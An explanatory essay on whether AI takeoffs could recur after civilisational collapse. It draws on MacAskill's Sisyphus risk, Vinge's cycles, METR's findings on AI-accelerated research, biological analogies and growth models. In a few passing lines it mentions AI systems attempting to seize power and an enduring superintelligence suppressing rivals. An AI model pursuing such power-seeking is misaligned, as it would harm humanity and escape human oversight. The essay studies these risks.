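# Could a superintelligence takeoff happen more than once? Collapse, recovery and repeated intelligence explosions

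## What it would mean for a takeoff to happen twice

An intelligence explosion, or takeoff, is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do so much of the work of improving AI that progress becomes far faster than when humans did it. Most writers on the subject treat it as a single event, after which the world never returns to its earlier state. Fewer have considered, more speculatively, whether the change might not last. A civilisation could go through a takeoff, lose the machines and knowledge behind it, spend generations without advanced technology, rebuild, and have a second takeoff. Nobody has observed such a cycle, and "more than one takeoff" could describe several quite different histories, so whether a takeoff could happen twice depends a good deal on how the terms are defined.

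### The basic terms

Superintelligence is an AI system, or a population of them, that far surpasses humans in practically all intellectual work. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described something close to it, which he called an "ultraintelligent machine". Ord (2026) quotes Good's argument in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines than people can. Ord points out that this argument implies the step can repeat: one system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the last at building its successor.

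A takeoff is the period in which AI's own contribution to AI development makes capabilities rise far faster than before and leads to superintelligence. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a speed-up that compresses years of advances into months or less. It comes from a loop in which AI systems that are good at research enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. A leading developer employs thousands of researchers today. Chan and colleagues estimate that its computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs. They also list four things that slow this loop: ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks are hard to automate, and some steps,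 such as a three-month training run, take time.

By this definition, a takeoff must end in superintelligence, so a period when AI speeds up AI research but the gains fizzle out well short of that doesn't count. The definition doesn't specify how long a takeoff lasts. In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge described a "hard take-off" lasting about a hundred hours, but added that most of his friends thought this terribly unlikely.

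Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. If a takeoff happened more than once, people could fail at alignment each time, and a society that had solved the problem before might no longer know how.

The philosopher William MacAskill defines a *catastrophic setback* as a catastrophe that returns civilisation to a technological level it had at least 100 years earlier. A *dark age* is the period after such a setback in which advanced technology, and much of the knowledge behind it, has vanished worldwide. The loss has to be worldwide because a region that collapses alone can eventually buy or copy what it lost from its neighbours. A *reset* is a setback deep enough that people would have to develop superintelligence again rather than switch it back on. A *rerun* is a later civilisation's development of advanced AI after a reset.

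A catastrophic setback and a reset will often coincide, but either can happen without the other. Suppose that superintelligence arrives in 2040. A war in 2045 that throws the world back to the technology of 1930 would be both. A disaster in 2300 that throws the world back to the technology of 2150 passes MacAskill's 100-year threshold for a catastrophic setback, but the technology of 2150 would presumably still include superintelligence, so nobody would have to invent it again. Conversely, a war in 2045 might destroy the chip factories and every copy of the advanced models, leaving the world with roughly the technology of 2020. That setback of 25 years is far short of the threshold, but it would force a rerun after a couple of unpleasant decades, with no dark age in between.

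### Three histories that could count as more than one takeoff

In the mildest case, progress accelerates, levels off and accelerates again, with no collapse in between. Ord expects self-improving AI to meet some limit, so that the explosive growth turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve. Certain mathematical models have capability rising to infinity by a fixed date, but he doubts that anyone in the field believes this would literally happen. Progress could accelerate again from the plateau. Chan and colleagues distinguish advances in software, which developers can feed back into research almost at once, from advances in hardware, which require years of manufacturing and construction. Software progress might therefore surge, stall for lack of chips, and surge again some years later when better chips arrive. This sequence is a conjecture based on their distinction, not a forecast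 they make. There could be more than two such accelerations, and everything learned in one would be available in the next.

A takeoff might also stop partway and resume. Chan and colleagues include the ability to pause particular AI research workloads in data centres among their options for governments, and Ord mentions enforced pauses when systems reach given levels of capability. If a government used such powers in the middle of a takeoff and lifted the restriction ten years later, the trained models, the chips and the published research would still exist, as would most of the people who understood them. It seems more natural to call this one takeoff with a gap in it than two takeoffs. A pause could become more like a collapse if it lasted long enough for the chip factories to close and for the last engineers who could run them to die. Whether there are one or two takeoffs therefore depends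 less on the length of the interruption than on whether the means of continuing survive it.

Only a full reset followed by a rerun gives a cycle with a dark age. The models are gone, along with the hardware to run them and the industries that could replace the hardware. The people who eventually build advanced AI again may know from books or ruins that it was done before, but they have to redo the work themselves, including alignment. This history requires more events than the other two, since it needs a catastrophe and a recovery as well as two takeoffs. It also has the most at stake, because humanity would again face a danger it had already survived.

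### Where the idea comes from

The idea that civilisation falls and rises in cycles is much older than the worry about AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has named one version of it "recurrent collapse". Vinge made the best-known connection between this idea and a takeoff in San Francisco in February 2007, in a talk to the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. He had taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and had done more than anyone to popularise the term "technological singularity". He used it to mean creating beings, or turning people into beings, that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension.

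Vinge (2007) argued in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* that a singularity makes long-term thinking more or less pointless, because nobody can see past it. He still regarded it as the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future, but for the talk he assumed it would not happen and asked what the next tens of thousands of years might look like. In his scenario, programmers never work out how to write the software a singularity would need. Large automation projects fail more and more spectacularly, demand for faster hardware falls because nobody can use it, chip makers slow down, and people come to call the period the "Age of Failed Dreams".

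Vinge then sketched three ways history might continue from there, plotting technology against population. In "A Return to MADness", the great powers go back to threatening each other with nuclear annihilation and one day carry out the threat. In "The Golden Age", population falls gently, living standards rise everywhere, and humanity settles into a long and prosperous maturity. In "The Wheel of Time", disasters and recoveries follow one another because the Earth is unstable and human technology can cause terrible destruction, so even with the best planning, civilisation sooner or later falls or at least staggers. Vinge wrote in his notes that he feared this was much more plausible than the Golden Age. The Long Now Foundation's summary of the talk goes slightly further, reporting that he rated it the most probable of the three. According to the summary, the heroes of such a world would be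 archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" who recover lost tools and techniques.

Vinge's Wheel of Time describes repeated cycles of collapse and recovery, but not repeated takeoffs. He stipulated from the start that the singularity does not happen, so none of the cycles includes a superintelligence. He claimed very little even about collapse and recovery. He asked how far population and technology would fall in each cycle and how long a cycle would last, pointed to a few books that had speculated about it (one of them his own novel), and conceded that "we know almost nothing about such cycles" beyond the likelihood that the worst could kill everyone.

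In an article released as a draft in December 2025, MacAskill considers a collapse that comes after superintelligence rather than before it. He argues that a world that had safely come through the development of superintelligence could still suffer a catastrophic setback from an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war, a failed attempt by AI systems to seize power or a slow decline. Its descendants would then have to develop advanced AI again and face the alignment problem again. People who worry about humanity's long-term future usually assume instead that building superintelligence is a single, uniquely dangerous period, and that civilisation either comes through it to lasting safety or does not.

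MacAskill uses the term *Sisyphus risk* for the extra existential risk a society faces because it might suffer such setbacks. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Let p be the chance of existential catastrophe in one run, and let q be the chance that a society which has avoided catastrophe later suffers a catastrophic setback. If there is at most one setback and the rerun is as dangerous as the first run, the total risk is p + (1 − p) × q × p, and the second term is the Sisyphus risk. If p and q are both 10%, the Sisyphus risk is 0.9 percentage points, which raises the total from 10% to 10.9%. MacAskill offers figures like these to illustrate the mechanism, not as measurements.

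Sisyphus risk measures danger, not the number of takeoffs. If every run were safe, the risk would be zero however often civilisation collapsed and started over. In the formula, MacAskill also assumes that civilisation recovers after the setback and goes through the second run, though whether it would is a large part of the question.

### What a second takeoff would require

Set out step by step, a takeoff followed by a dark age and another takeoff needs all of the following to hold:

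1. Something can undo the first takeoff, so that superintelligence stops operating and nobody can restart it.
2. Some people survive whatever undoes it.
3. The survivors or their descendants rebuild an industrial society.
4. That society develops advanced AI again, and the AI takes off.
5. No absorbing state comes first.

In probability theory, an "absorbing state" is a condition that a process can enter but never leave. Extinction is the obvious example. Another is a civilisation so stable that it never collapses, which could be safe and flourishing but would still rule out further takeoffs. Lock-in, in which values or institutions stay fixed for an extremely long time, can have the same effect for as long as it holds. So can pre-emption, in which the first success at something removes the chance for later, independent successes, for example if a superintelligence endured and kept rivals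 from arising. Unlike the other conditions, which each apply at a particular moment, an absorbing state could arrive at any point between the first takeoff and the second.

The chance of a second takeoff is the product of the chances of these five conditions, each estimated assuming the earlier ones hold. Even if each had an 80% chance, the product would be only about 33%. If any one of them had a 5% chance, the product could not exceed 5%.

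The words "on the supposition that the ones before it hold" matter because the conditions are not independent. A disaster that spares the chip factories and the engineers does not undo the takeoff, while one so thorough that no machine keeps running may leave nobody alive to rebuild. The cycle needs a catastrophe between these extremes, and it is not obvious how wide that range is. The first and last conditions are also in tension, because whatever makes a superintelligence hard to destroy also makes it more likely to be permanent.

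Evidence on the separate conditions is uneven and mostly indirect. Vinge complained in 2007 that humanity has essentially one experiment to observe, its own history, which does not yet include a completed takeoff.

### Whether a first takeoff has begun

In September 2026 Chan and colleagues judged that the productivity gains from automating AI research were not yet large enough to trigger an intelligence explosion, though gains from newer systems were probably getting close. Stronger evidence came in November, when METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risk, reported on an eleven-week study of research inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR found scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence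 interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's best guess was that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez takes this to mean that the company might be on the verge of recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better successor.

The estimate is less firm than the headline figure suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also cannot easily check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

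A doubling also falls short of compressing years of progress into months, and human researchers still direct the work. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, written before METR's findings came out, the futurist Ramez Naam calculated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he allows that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. So AI has probably begun to accelerate AI research at one company at least, but researchers have not shown that a full takeoff is under way.

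## What warm-bloodedness, language and farming show about one-time and repeated transitions

No takeoff has been completed, so the nearest evidence comes from other large transitions. Warm-bloodedness, language and farming are useful to compare because they seem to have arisen different numbers of times. It also matters whether any group later lost one of them and whether it came back, because a return after a loss is the closest parallel to a second takeoff after a dark age.

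### Warm-bloodedness

A warm-blooded animal, or endotherm, keeps its body at a high and nearly constant temperature, mostly by producing the heat itself. Cold-blooded animals such as lizards depend on the warmth around them. Producing heat takes a lot of energy. Grigg, Nowack and colleagues (2021) put the resting metabolic rate of birds and mammals at five to ten times that of cold-blooded animals in *Whole‐body endothermy*. But endothermy gives an animal stamina, speed and the ability to live in cold places.

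Biologists have long thought that mammals and birds evolved warm-bloodedness separately. Fossils do not preserve body temperature, so the evidence is indirect, and some of it comes from the ear. Vertebrates sense head turns with small, looped, fluid-filled ducts. In a warmer body the fluid is thinner and the ducts respond more slowly, so a lineage that warms up needs ducts of a different shape. The ducts rot away, but the bony canals around them fossilise. Araújo, David and colleagues (2022), in *Inner ear biomechanics reveals a Late Triassic origin for mammalian endothermy*, checked on living animals that canal shape tracks body temperature, then measured the canals of 56 extinct species from the mammal line and its side branches. They found an abrupt rise in body temperature of 5–9 °C about 233 million years ago, which brought the forerunners of mammals to roughly 34 °C.

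The same measurements suggest that warmth was lost and then regained. Body temperatures on the mammal line rose by as much as 3–4 °C, probably fell back to the old level, and only then made the large jump. A repeated takeoff would follow the same order, but the evidence for the fall is thin. It rests on three species, and canal shape predicts temperature much better for large groups than for single species. Araújo and colleagues also class all the animals before the jump as cold-blooded, so the line lost a few degrees of warmth rather than warm-bloodedness itself.

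Other methods give different dates. Oxygen isotopes in bones and teeth also vary with body temperature, and *Oxygen isotopes suggest elevated thermometabolism within multiple Permo-Triassic therapsid clades* uses them to place the origin of mammalian warm-bloodedness in the middle to late Permian, at least about 20 million years earlier. It also reports a separate origin in the dicynodonts, an extinct group of plant-eaters related to mammals, and *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* raises the possibility of two origins within that group alone. According to Grigg and colleagues, a consensus is forming that warm-bloodedness in the line leading to birds arose in the late Permian or early Triassic, roughly 250 million years ago and long before birds existed.

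Grigg and colleagues favour a single origin, in a common ancestor of mammals, birds and reptiles that lived more than 300 million years ago. Their biochemical evidence is that both birds and mammals seem to warm themselves with a calcium pump in their muscles that can run without moving any calcium, releasing the energy as heat. The resemblance is considerable but incomplete, and nobody has proved that the protein controlling the process in mammals does the same job in birds. They also cite fossils of *Dimetrodon*, an early relative of mammals with a sail on its back that reached 1.5 metres above its heart. They argue that pumping blood that high would have required the blood pressure of a warm-blooded animal, but acknowledge that other researchers, using a different method, have classed *Dimetrodon* as cold-blooded. Estimates of how many times full warm-bloodedness arose therefore range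 from one to four.

Fewer origins of warm-bloodedness would mean that it was lost more often. If the common ancestor was warm-blooded, then lizards, snakes and turtles all descend from animals that lost it. Crocodiles are the best-studied candidate for such a loss. Grigg and colleagues found good evidence of warm-bloodedness in many extinct groups on the crocodile branch, whereas *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* says only that the common ancestor of crocodiles and dinosaurs may already have had it. *Diverging trends in erythrocyte size elucidate cardiovascular evolution in stem dinosaurs* suggests how the loss could have happened. Crocodiles have unusually large red blood cells and heart valves that let blood bypass the lungs, which lowers their metabolic rate. On this account, they evolved these features when their land-living ancestors returned to the water and began ambushing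 prey, which takes little energy. If that is right, the crocodile line lost warm-bloodedness once its benefits no longer justified the energy it used, and no living crocodile has regained it.

Partial warm-bloodedness is far more common than the full version. Swordfish warm their eyes, some sharks retain heat from their swimming muscles, and some pythons shiver to warm their eggs. *The living dinosaur* notes that part-time warm-bloodedness evolved separately several times. An early or partial stage of a transition can therefore be easy to reach even if the full version is rare. If AI speeds up research somewhat and the gains then stall, that may be such a stage.

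### Language

Humans are the only living lineage with full language, and every known human society has it. No population has ever lost the capacity, so there are no cases of recovery to study.

Language may have arisen more than once. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, point out that nearly all the abilities behind human technology, including communication and the passing on of learned behaviour, exist in other animals. Human-like intelligence might have evolved several times among our extinct relatives, with modern humans then driving the others out, though researchers still dispute whether this happened to the Neanderthals. Speech leaves no fossils, so it would be very hard to tell whether an extinct relative had language.

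By contrast, people create new individual languages fairly quickly. In the late 1970s, a new school in Managua, Nicaragua, brought together deaf children who had mostly grown up apart. Their teachers had little success teaching them spoken Spanish, but the children pooled the gestures they had used at home, and younger children who joined them turned the mixture into a language with its own grammar. Something similar happened in Al-Sayyid, a Bedouin village in the Negev desert where many people inherit deafness. The first deaf children were born there in the 1930s, and by the second generation of signers the village had a sign language with a regular word order, different from that of the spoken languages around it.

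These cases show the difference between a capacity and the things people make with it. The capacity for language took evolution a very long time and may have arisen only once, but children who had it needed only each other's company to create a sign language within a generation or two. Survivors of a reset would still have human brains, so they would not have to evolve the ability to do mathematics or build machines. But to build advanced AI again, they would also need mines, power stations and chip factories.

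### Farming

Farming has the clearest record of repeated invention. *Let's go fishing*, a study of how small societies obtain their food, counts at least eleven regions where people independently domesticated plants or animals, and notes that researchers have proposed several more. The earliest cereals that show physical signs of domestication date to about 12,000–11,000 years ago. *Brazilian and Mexican experiences in the study of incipient domestication* dates the oldest domesticated squash in the American tropics to about 10,000 years ago, and *Advances in Genomics Approaches Shed Light on Crop Domestication* dates maize in Mexico to about 9,000. *Unravelling domestication* reports that in China, millets were changing under cultivation in the north by 6,500 years ago and rice in the centre around 6,000 years ago. These dates record changes in the plants, and people had probably tended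 wild cereals long before those changes.

The people who domesticated maize in Mexico can't have learned farming from the people who domesticated wheat in the Fertile Crescent. Farming is therefore strong evidence that humans in different places, working with different plants, will arrive at the same general solution, but weaker evidence that they will do so under any conditions. Our species existed for a few hundred thousand years without farming, and then people in several regions took it up within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. *Let's go fishing* calls this timing unforeseen and reports that archaeologists still do not agree on an explanation. An obvious candidate is a change in climate that made farming worthwhile in many places at once. If so, all eleven origins depended on the same external condition and might not have happened without it.

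Some societies have given up farming. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, descended from Polynesian farmers whose tropical crops would not grow in the colder climate, so they lived by fishing, hunting and gathering. Some archaeologists also think that people in Britain largely abandoned cereals around 3300 BC, relied on livestock and wild foods such as hazelnuts, and took up cereals again on a large scale in the Bronze Age, though others doubt that the break was so sharp. Even if it was, the rest of Europe still grew cereals, so people in Britain could get seed and skills from their neighbours, much as the Greeks borrowed an alphabet after losing writing. There is no known case of farming disappearing from the whole world and starting again.

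### Lost evidence

Biologists have argued for decades about whether the history of life would turn out the same way twice. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought this was extremely unlikely because that history depended on so many improbable events. Vermeij (2006), in *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations*, tested the claim by comparing 23 innovations that supposedly arose once, including the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language, with 55 that clearly arose many times.

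The supposedly unique innovations turned out to be significantly older than the repeated ones. According to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*, most go back more than half a billion years, with human language the notable exception. Vermeij attributed the pattern largely to lost evidence. Many groups that independently acquire a useful trait remain small. Among groups that had acquired a repeated innovation fairly recently and had a fossil record, he found that 50 to 75% contained five species or fewer. A group that small can easily die out and leave no trace, and after a billion years only the descendants of one successful lineage may remain. Two early origins in closely related lineages can also become impossible to tell apart because so many genetic changes accumulate in both.

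An amoeba called *Paulinella* shows how easily this could happen. Plants and algae can photosynthesise because an ancient cell took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. But *Paulinella*'s ancestors took in a different bacterium only 90–140 million years ago, and some researchers now regard the result as a second origin of the same kind of photosynthetic structure. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. Mills and colleagues observe that if those three species had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognised a second origin.

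Vermeij's survey doesn't establish his conclusion that the broad course of evolution is predictable, because the age difference would also appear if the earliest innovations were harder, or if they had more time to crowd out imitators. It does establish that apparent uniqueness is poor evidence of difficulty when the event is very old. Lost evidence is less of a problem for a takeoff, at least for the recent past, because archaeologists would surely have noticed a chip industry as recent as the Bronze Age.

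Researchers have also found that evolution repeats adaptations more easily than the genetic changes that produce them. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* describes work showing that the longer lineages have been apart, the less likely they are to reach the same adaptation through the same genetic changes. A later civilisation might likewise develop advanced AI by different methods, in which case an alignment technique that worked the first time might not work the second time.

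### The hard-steps model

The most developed argument that some transitions are extremely improbable comes from the physicist Brandon Carter. In 1983 he noted that humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. He saw no reason for the time that evolution usually takes to produce intelligent observers to be related to the lifetime of a star. If it usually took far less than ten billion years, humans should have appeared much earlier. If it took about ten billion years, that would be an odd coincidence. Carter therefore favoured the remaining possibility, that evolution usually needs far longer than a star's lifetime. On most planets, time would then run out before observers evolved, and on the few where they did appear, they would tend to appear late.

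He explained the delay by one or more hard steps. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines these as essential steps that are "against the odds within the allowed time". Suppose that a step has a small constant chance r of happening in each billion years. Over a period of t billion years that is short compared with 1/r, the chance that it has happened is about rt. If n such steps must happen in order, the chance that they all have is about

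r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ × tⁿ / n!

where the division by n! reflects the fact that only one of the possible orderings is the right one. With five hard steps, doubling the available time multiplies the chance of success by 32. The chance itself can still be tiny. If each of the five takes 50 billion years on average, the chance of completing them all within five billion years is about one in 12 million.

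Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, apply the same power law to the whole universe. Because the chance of success climbs so steeply with time, they calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should appear later than today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet remains habitable for more than 50 billion years. Humanity therefore looks strangely early. To explain this, they propose that some civilisations expand through space and prevent others from arising wherever they go, so advanced life has to appear before the expansion arrives. In their model, advanced life is rare to begin with because the steps are hard, and the first to succeed stops many later attempts.

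The usual candidates for hard steps on Earth are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Mills and colleagues concede that these fit the model fairly well. All five look like one-time events and, as expected under the model, the gaps between them are roughly similar, averaging 0.84 billion years. But they doubt that any of the five was improbable, and suggest that each had to wait until the Earth could support it. Humans need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and a fire in the open air needs about 88%. The atmosphere reached such levels reliably only about 400 million years ago, so an industry based on burning fuel was impossible for the first 91% of the Earth's history, however easy it might have been afterwards. Mills and colleagues present their account as a testable alternative to the hard-steps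 model, not a disproof of it.

A second takeoff wouldn't have to overcome most of this difficulty again, because a setback that leaves people alive doesn't undo the origin of life or of complex cells, even if each was extremely lucky. It might undo farming, industry and computing, so a second takeoff would depend on how hard those steps are for a species that already has language. Of the three, only farming clearly arose independently several times.

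### Why one success is hard to interpret

Mills and colleagues also suggest pre-emption as a reason why some transitions happened only once. The most fully developed example is the ability to live on light, which arose twice, once using chlorophyll and once using a simpler pigment called retinal, and never again in more than three billion years.

Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (2026), in *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, modelled how much energy each system yields for the protein a cell has to build. Chlorophyll systems are large and extract a lot of energy from a given amount of light, so they do best in dim conditions. Retinal systems are small, need little protein and do best in bright light. In the model, retinal systems overtake chlorophyll systems at close to the brightness where they start to be over-represented in the real ocean. Together the two cover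 the whole range of brightness, and any new system would start out less efficient than both and lose. Burnetti and colleagues think the second system became established despite the first only because it could also use light to build living matter from carbon dioxide. Their model makes pre-emption plausible, but it can't show that other systems actually arose and failed.

A first success can also prevent a second by destroying the conditions that produced it. Biologists call this pulling up the ladder. Life probably began in an atmosphere without oxygen. Photosynthesis later added oxygen to the air, so life could hardly start the same way today, even if nothing ate the first cells.

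A single origin is hard to interpret, as some invented figures show. Suppose an innovation could arise any number of times over a long period, each time independently. If the expected number of origins is 0.01, it will probably never arise, but if it does, the chance that it arose only once is about 99.5%. If the expected number is 5 and nothing prevents repeats, there will be exactly one origin in only about 3% of the cases where it arises at all. If the expected number would be 5 but the first success blocks the rest, there will be exactly one origin in every case where it arises. Someone who sees a single origin can therefore be fairly sure that the innovation was not both easy and free to repeat, but can't tell whether it was very improbable or was easy but blocked after the first success.

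The difference matters if the first success disappears. Over another period of the same length, the improbable innovation has about a 1% chance of arising again, while the easy one, with its competitor gone, has a more than 99% chance. If the ladder has gone too, even an easy innovation may never return. The same history is therefore compatible with very different chances of a rerun.

There is a little evidence about what happens after catastrophes remove established species. UC Davis' *Evolution of New Physical Traits in Mollusks has Declined* describes a study by Vermeij and others of 96 traits in the history of molluscs. Forty-six arose in the first 96 million years and only 50 in the next 444 million, so the rate fell to about a quarter of its earlier level. But unusual traits became more frequent again after mass extinctions. The researchers suggest that conditions after an extinction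 favour such traits, which is roughly what one would expect if established species had been suppressing new competitors. However, the traits that appeared were new ones rather than replacements for those the extinctions had destroyed.

### How far the comparison reaches

Most of the repeated origins described so far happened in parallel, not after an earlier loss. Birds and mammals became warm-blooded independently, and people in China and Mexico took up farming independently. Parallel origins show that a result can be reached from several starting points, which is some reason to think a takeoff could happen again, but they don't show that a lineage can recover what it has lost. If the ancestors of crocodiles were warm-blooded, crocodiles show that a lineage can survive such a loss without ever reversing it.

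Today's world economy is also more like a single lineage than like eleven centres of farming. Competing AI companies use many of the same published ideas and depend on the same few suppliers of advanced chips, so one company's success could spread quickly to the rest or shut them out. Counting each company as an independent attempt would exaggerate how often a takeoff could arise. A worldwide collapse, however, might increase the number of independent attempts. If the survivors lived in regions that had lost touch with one another, each region could try to rebuild, and only one would need to succeed.

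People can learn from written records, but a lineage that loses a trait, as crocodiles' ancestors lost warm-bloodedness, has no such record of how it worked. A later society might learn roughly how advanced AI had worked from even a few legible books, so biological cases probably understate the chance of a return. Evolution also has far more time to repeat a transition. A delay of 20 million years hardly matters in the history of mammals, but it would be far too long for anyone planning for human recovery.

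Carter's reasoning about observers also needs changes before it applies to a takeoff. We could only have found ourselves on a planet where intelligent life appeared, so our existence is little evidence of how easily it appears. But people can live in a world without a takeoff, and so far they always have. A takeoff would therefore be real evidence that takeoffs are not extraordinarily hard, at least under the conditions of the time. Someone who had thought a 1% chance and a 99% chance equally likely should, after seeing a takeoff, be 99% confident in the higher figure. This inference would still hold after the civilisation collapsed, but it would apply to a later society only to the extent that its resources, population and motives were similar.

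Each of the three transitions resembles a takeoff in a different respect. The ancestors of crocodiles may have lost a high metabolism because it took too much energy to maintain, and a poorer society might give up advanced AI for lack of the constant electricity and replacement hardware it needs. Language is a better comparison for how one takeoff could prevent another. Humans now dominate the planet so completely that another talking species would have little room to develop, and an enduring superintelligence could leave later rivals in the same position. Farming is the closest match overall because it developed through learned skills rather than genes, spread by copying, and seems to have depended on outside conditions that were not always present. Unlike advanced AI in a reset, however, farming never disappeared everywhere at once.

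## Growth models with more than one explosion

A growth model describes how fast something grows at each level it reaches. Most models relevant to a takeoff cover population, cities or the world economy, and most contain a single acceleration. A few contain several, either because growth stalls and restarts or because a collapse separates one acceleration from the next.

### Exponential growth and faster kinds

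Ord begins with the equation behind many mathematical treatments of an intelligence explosion:

dA/dt = k × Aʳ

Here A is some measure of capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, k is a constant, and r determines how strongly current capability affects that speed. When r is 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast. This is ordinary exponential growth, and every doubling takes the same time. When r is greater than 1, doubling the capability more than doubles the speed, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The curve then reaches infinity in a finite time.

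Suppose capability starts at 1, k is 0.25 per year and r is 2. Capability reaches 2 after two years, 4 after three years and 8 after three and a half, and it passes every finite level before the end of the fourth year. Exponential growth with the same first doubling would reach only 4 by then. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a way this could happen. If AI systems did all the work of making computers faster, each doubling of computer speed would also double the speed at which they worked, so the next doubling would take half as long.

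Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. In Ord's example, a capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, the growth rate rises forever, but capability is always finite. A rising growth rate is therefore poor evidence that a curve will reach infinity in finite time.

### Why an explosion stops

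No real process follows such a curve all the way. One obstacle is that improvements to AI come in steps, because somebody or something has to design, train and deploy a new system before it can help to build the next. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*. If it cannot fall below some minimum, only a finite number of steps can happen before any given date, and if each improvement is finite, so is their total. In the example above, suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. Capability still reaches 16 after three years and nine months, but from then on its growth is exponential, though still extremely fast. It doubles every three months and reaches 512 after five years.

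The other obstacle is a ceiling on capability itself, which would produce the S-shaped curve that Ord expects. A common equation for this multiplies the exponential growth rate by (1 − A/K), where A is capability and K is the highest level the system can support. This factor has little effect while A is far below K, but growth falls towards zero as A approaches K. If something later raises K a hundredfold, growth resumes at nearly its original exponential rate.

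A second takeoff of this kind is possible only if the first one stops at a ceiling that can be raised. Some of the possible ceilings Ord lists are fixed, since even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and some problems may be intractable for any intelligence. Others are limits of a particular technology. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, the best possible neural network may make poor use of its computing power, and the available training data may leave out whole areas of knowledge. An AI that stalled at one of these limits could take off again after a better kind of chip or learning method was invented.

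Some researchers think technology has always grown this way. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* describes Meyer and Vallée's 1975 argument that progress in fields such as power generation and manufacturing was faster than exponential overall but consisted of many smaller S-curves, one for each technology. The plateaus between these curves can be too short to notice. If an AI reached its first plateau and found the next technology within weeks, it would be hard to say that one takeoff had ended and another had begun.

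### Hanson's growth modes

The best-known model with repeated accelerations comes from Hanson (2000). In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, he fitted estimates of world output over two million years with a combination of three exponential curves, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Sandberg reports that output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting mode, every 909 years in the farming mode and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode. The growth rate was roughly constant within each mode, and the economy grew by a factor of a few hundred before a much faster mode began.

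Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" another growth mode within about a century, with a doubling time measured in days. The shift from hunting to farming shortened the doubling time about 250-fold, and the shift from farming to industry shortened it about 140-fold. A third shift of similar size would bring it down to between nine and sixteen days. Hanson did not base this on anything about AI, though machines that can replace human workers are an obvious possible cause.

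His model allows a long series of takeoffs, since nothing in it makes the fourth growth mode the last, but people living through them would probably describe a single event. If each mode lasts for about eight doublings, the fourth would be over in two to four months and the fifth in less than a day.

Each growth mode in Hanson's sequence built on what the previous one had produced, and farming did not have to disappear before industry could arrive. The sequence is therefore a precedent for successive accelerations, but not for recovery after a dark age. It also has only three modes, so a prediction of a third transition rests on just two earlier ones.

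### Cities that must keep innovating

A model in which growth ends in collapse unless something intervenes comes from a 2007 study of cities by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues. They found that measures of wealth and innovation rise more than in proportion to a city's population, so a city twice as large produces more than twice as much. In the form that Sandberg gives, their growth equation is

dX/dt = (Y₀/E) × X^β − (R/E) × X

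X is the size of the city, and Y₀ × X^β is the amount of resources available to it each year. Maintaining each existing unit takes R per year, and adding a new unit takes E. The first term is how fast the city could grow without upkeep, and the second is how much upkeep reduces that growth.

The outcome depends on the exponent β. If β is below 1, upkeep eventually uses up all the resources and the city settles at a final size, much as an animal does. If β is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If β is above 1, the surplus grows faster than the city, and a city already large enough to cover its upkeep would reach infinite size in finite time.

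Bettencourt and colleagues did not think a city could get that far, because resources would run out and growth would reverse, ending in collapse. A sufficiently large innovation could postpone the collapse by lifting the limit on resources, which would start a new cycle of growth. But the time available in each cycle is proportional to 1/X^(β−1), where X is the city's size at the start of that cycle, so a growing city would have to innovate faster and faster to keep avoiding collapse. If β is 1.2, the first cycle lasts 100 years and the city starts each cycle ten times larger than it started the last, the next three cycles would last about 63, 40 and 25 years. Even an endless series of cycles would take only about 270 years in total.

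In 2022 Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett extended this reasoning to whole civilisations. They proposed that if a civilisation became connected closely enough to behave like one global city, crises would eventually come faster than it could innovate its way out of them. It would then collapse, unless it recognised the problem in time and deliberately gave up rapid growth. A collapse might leave survivors who could start again, but a deliberate and lasting slowdown would probably prevent another takeoff.

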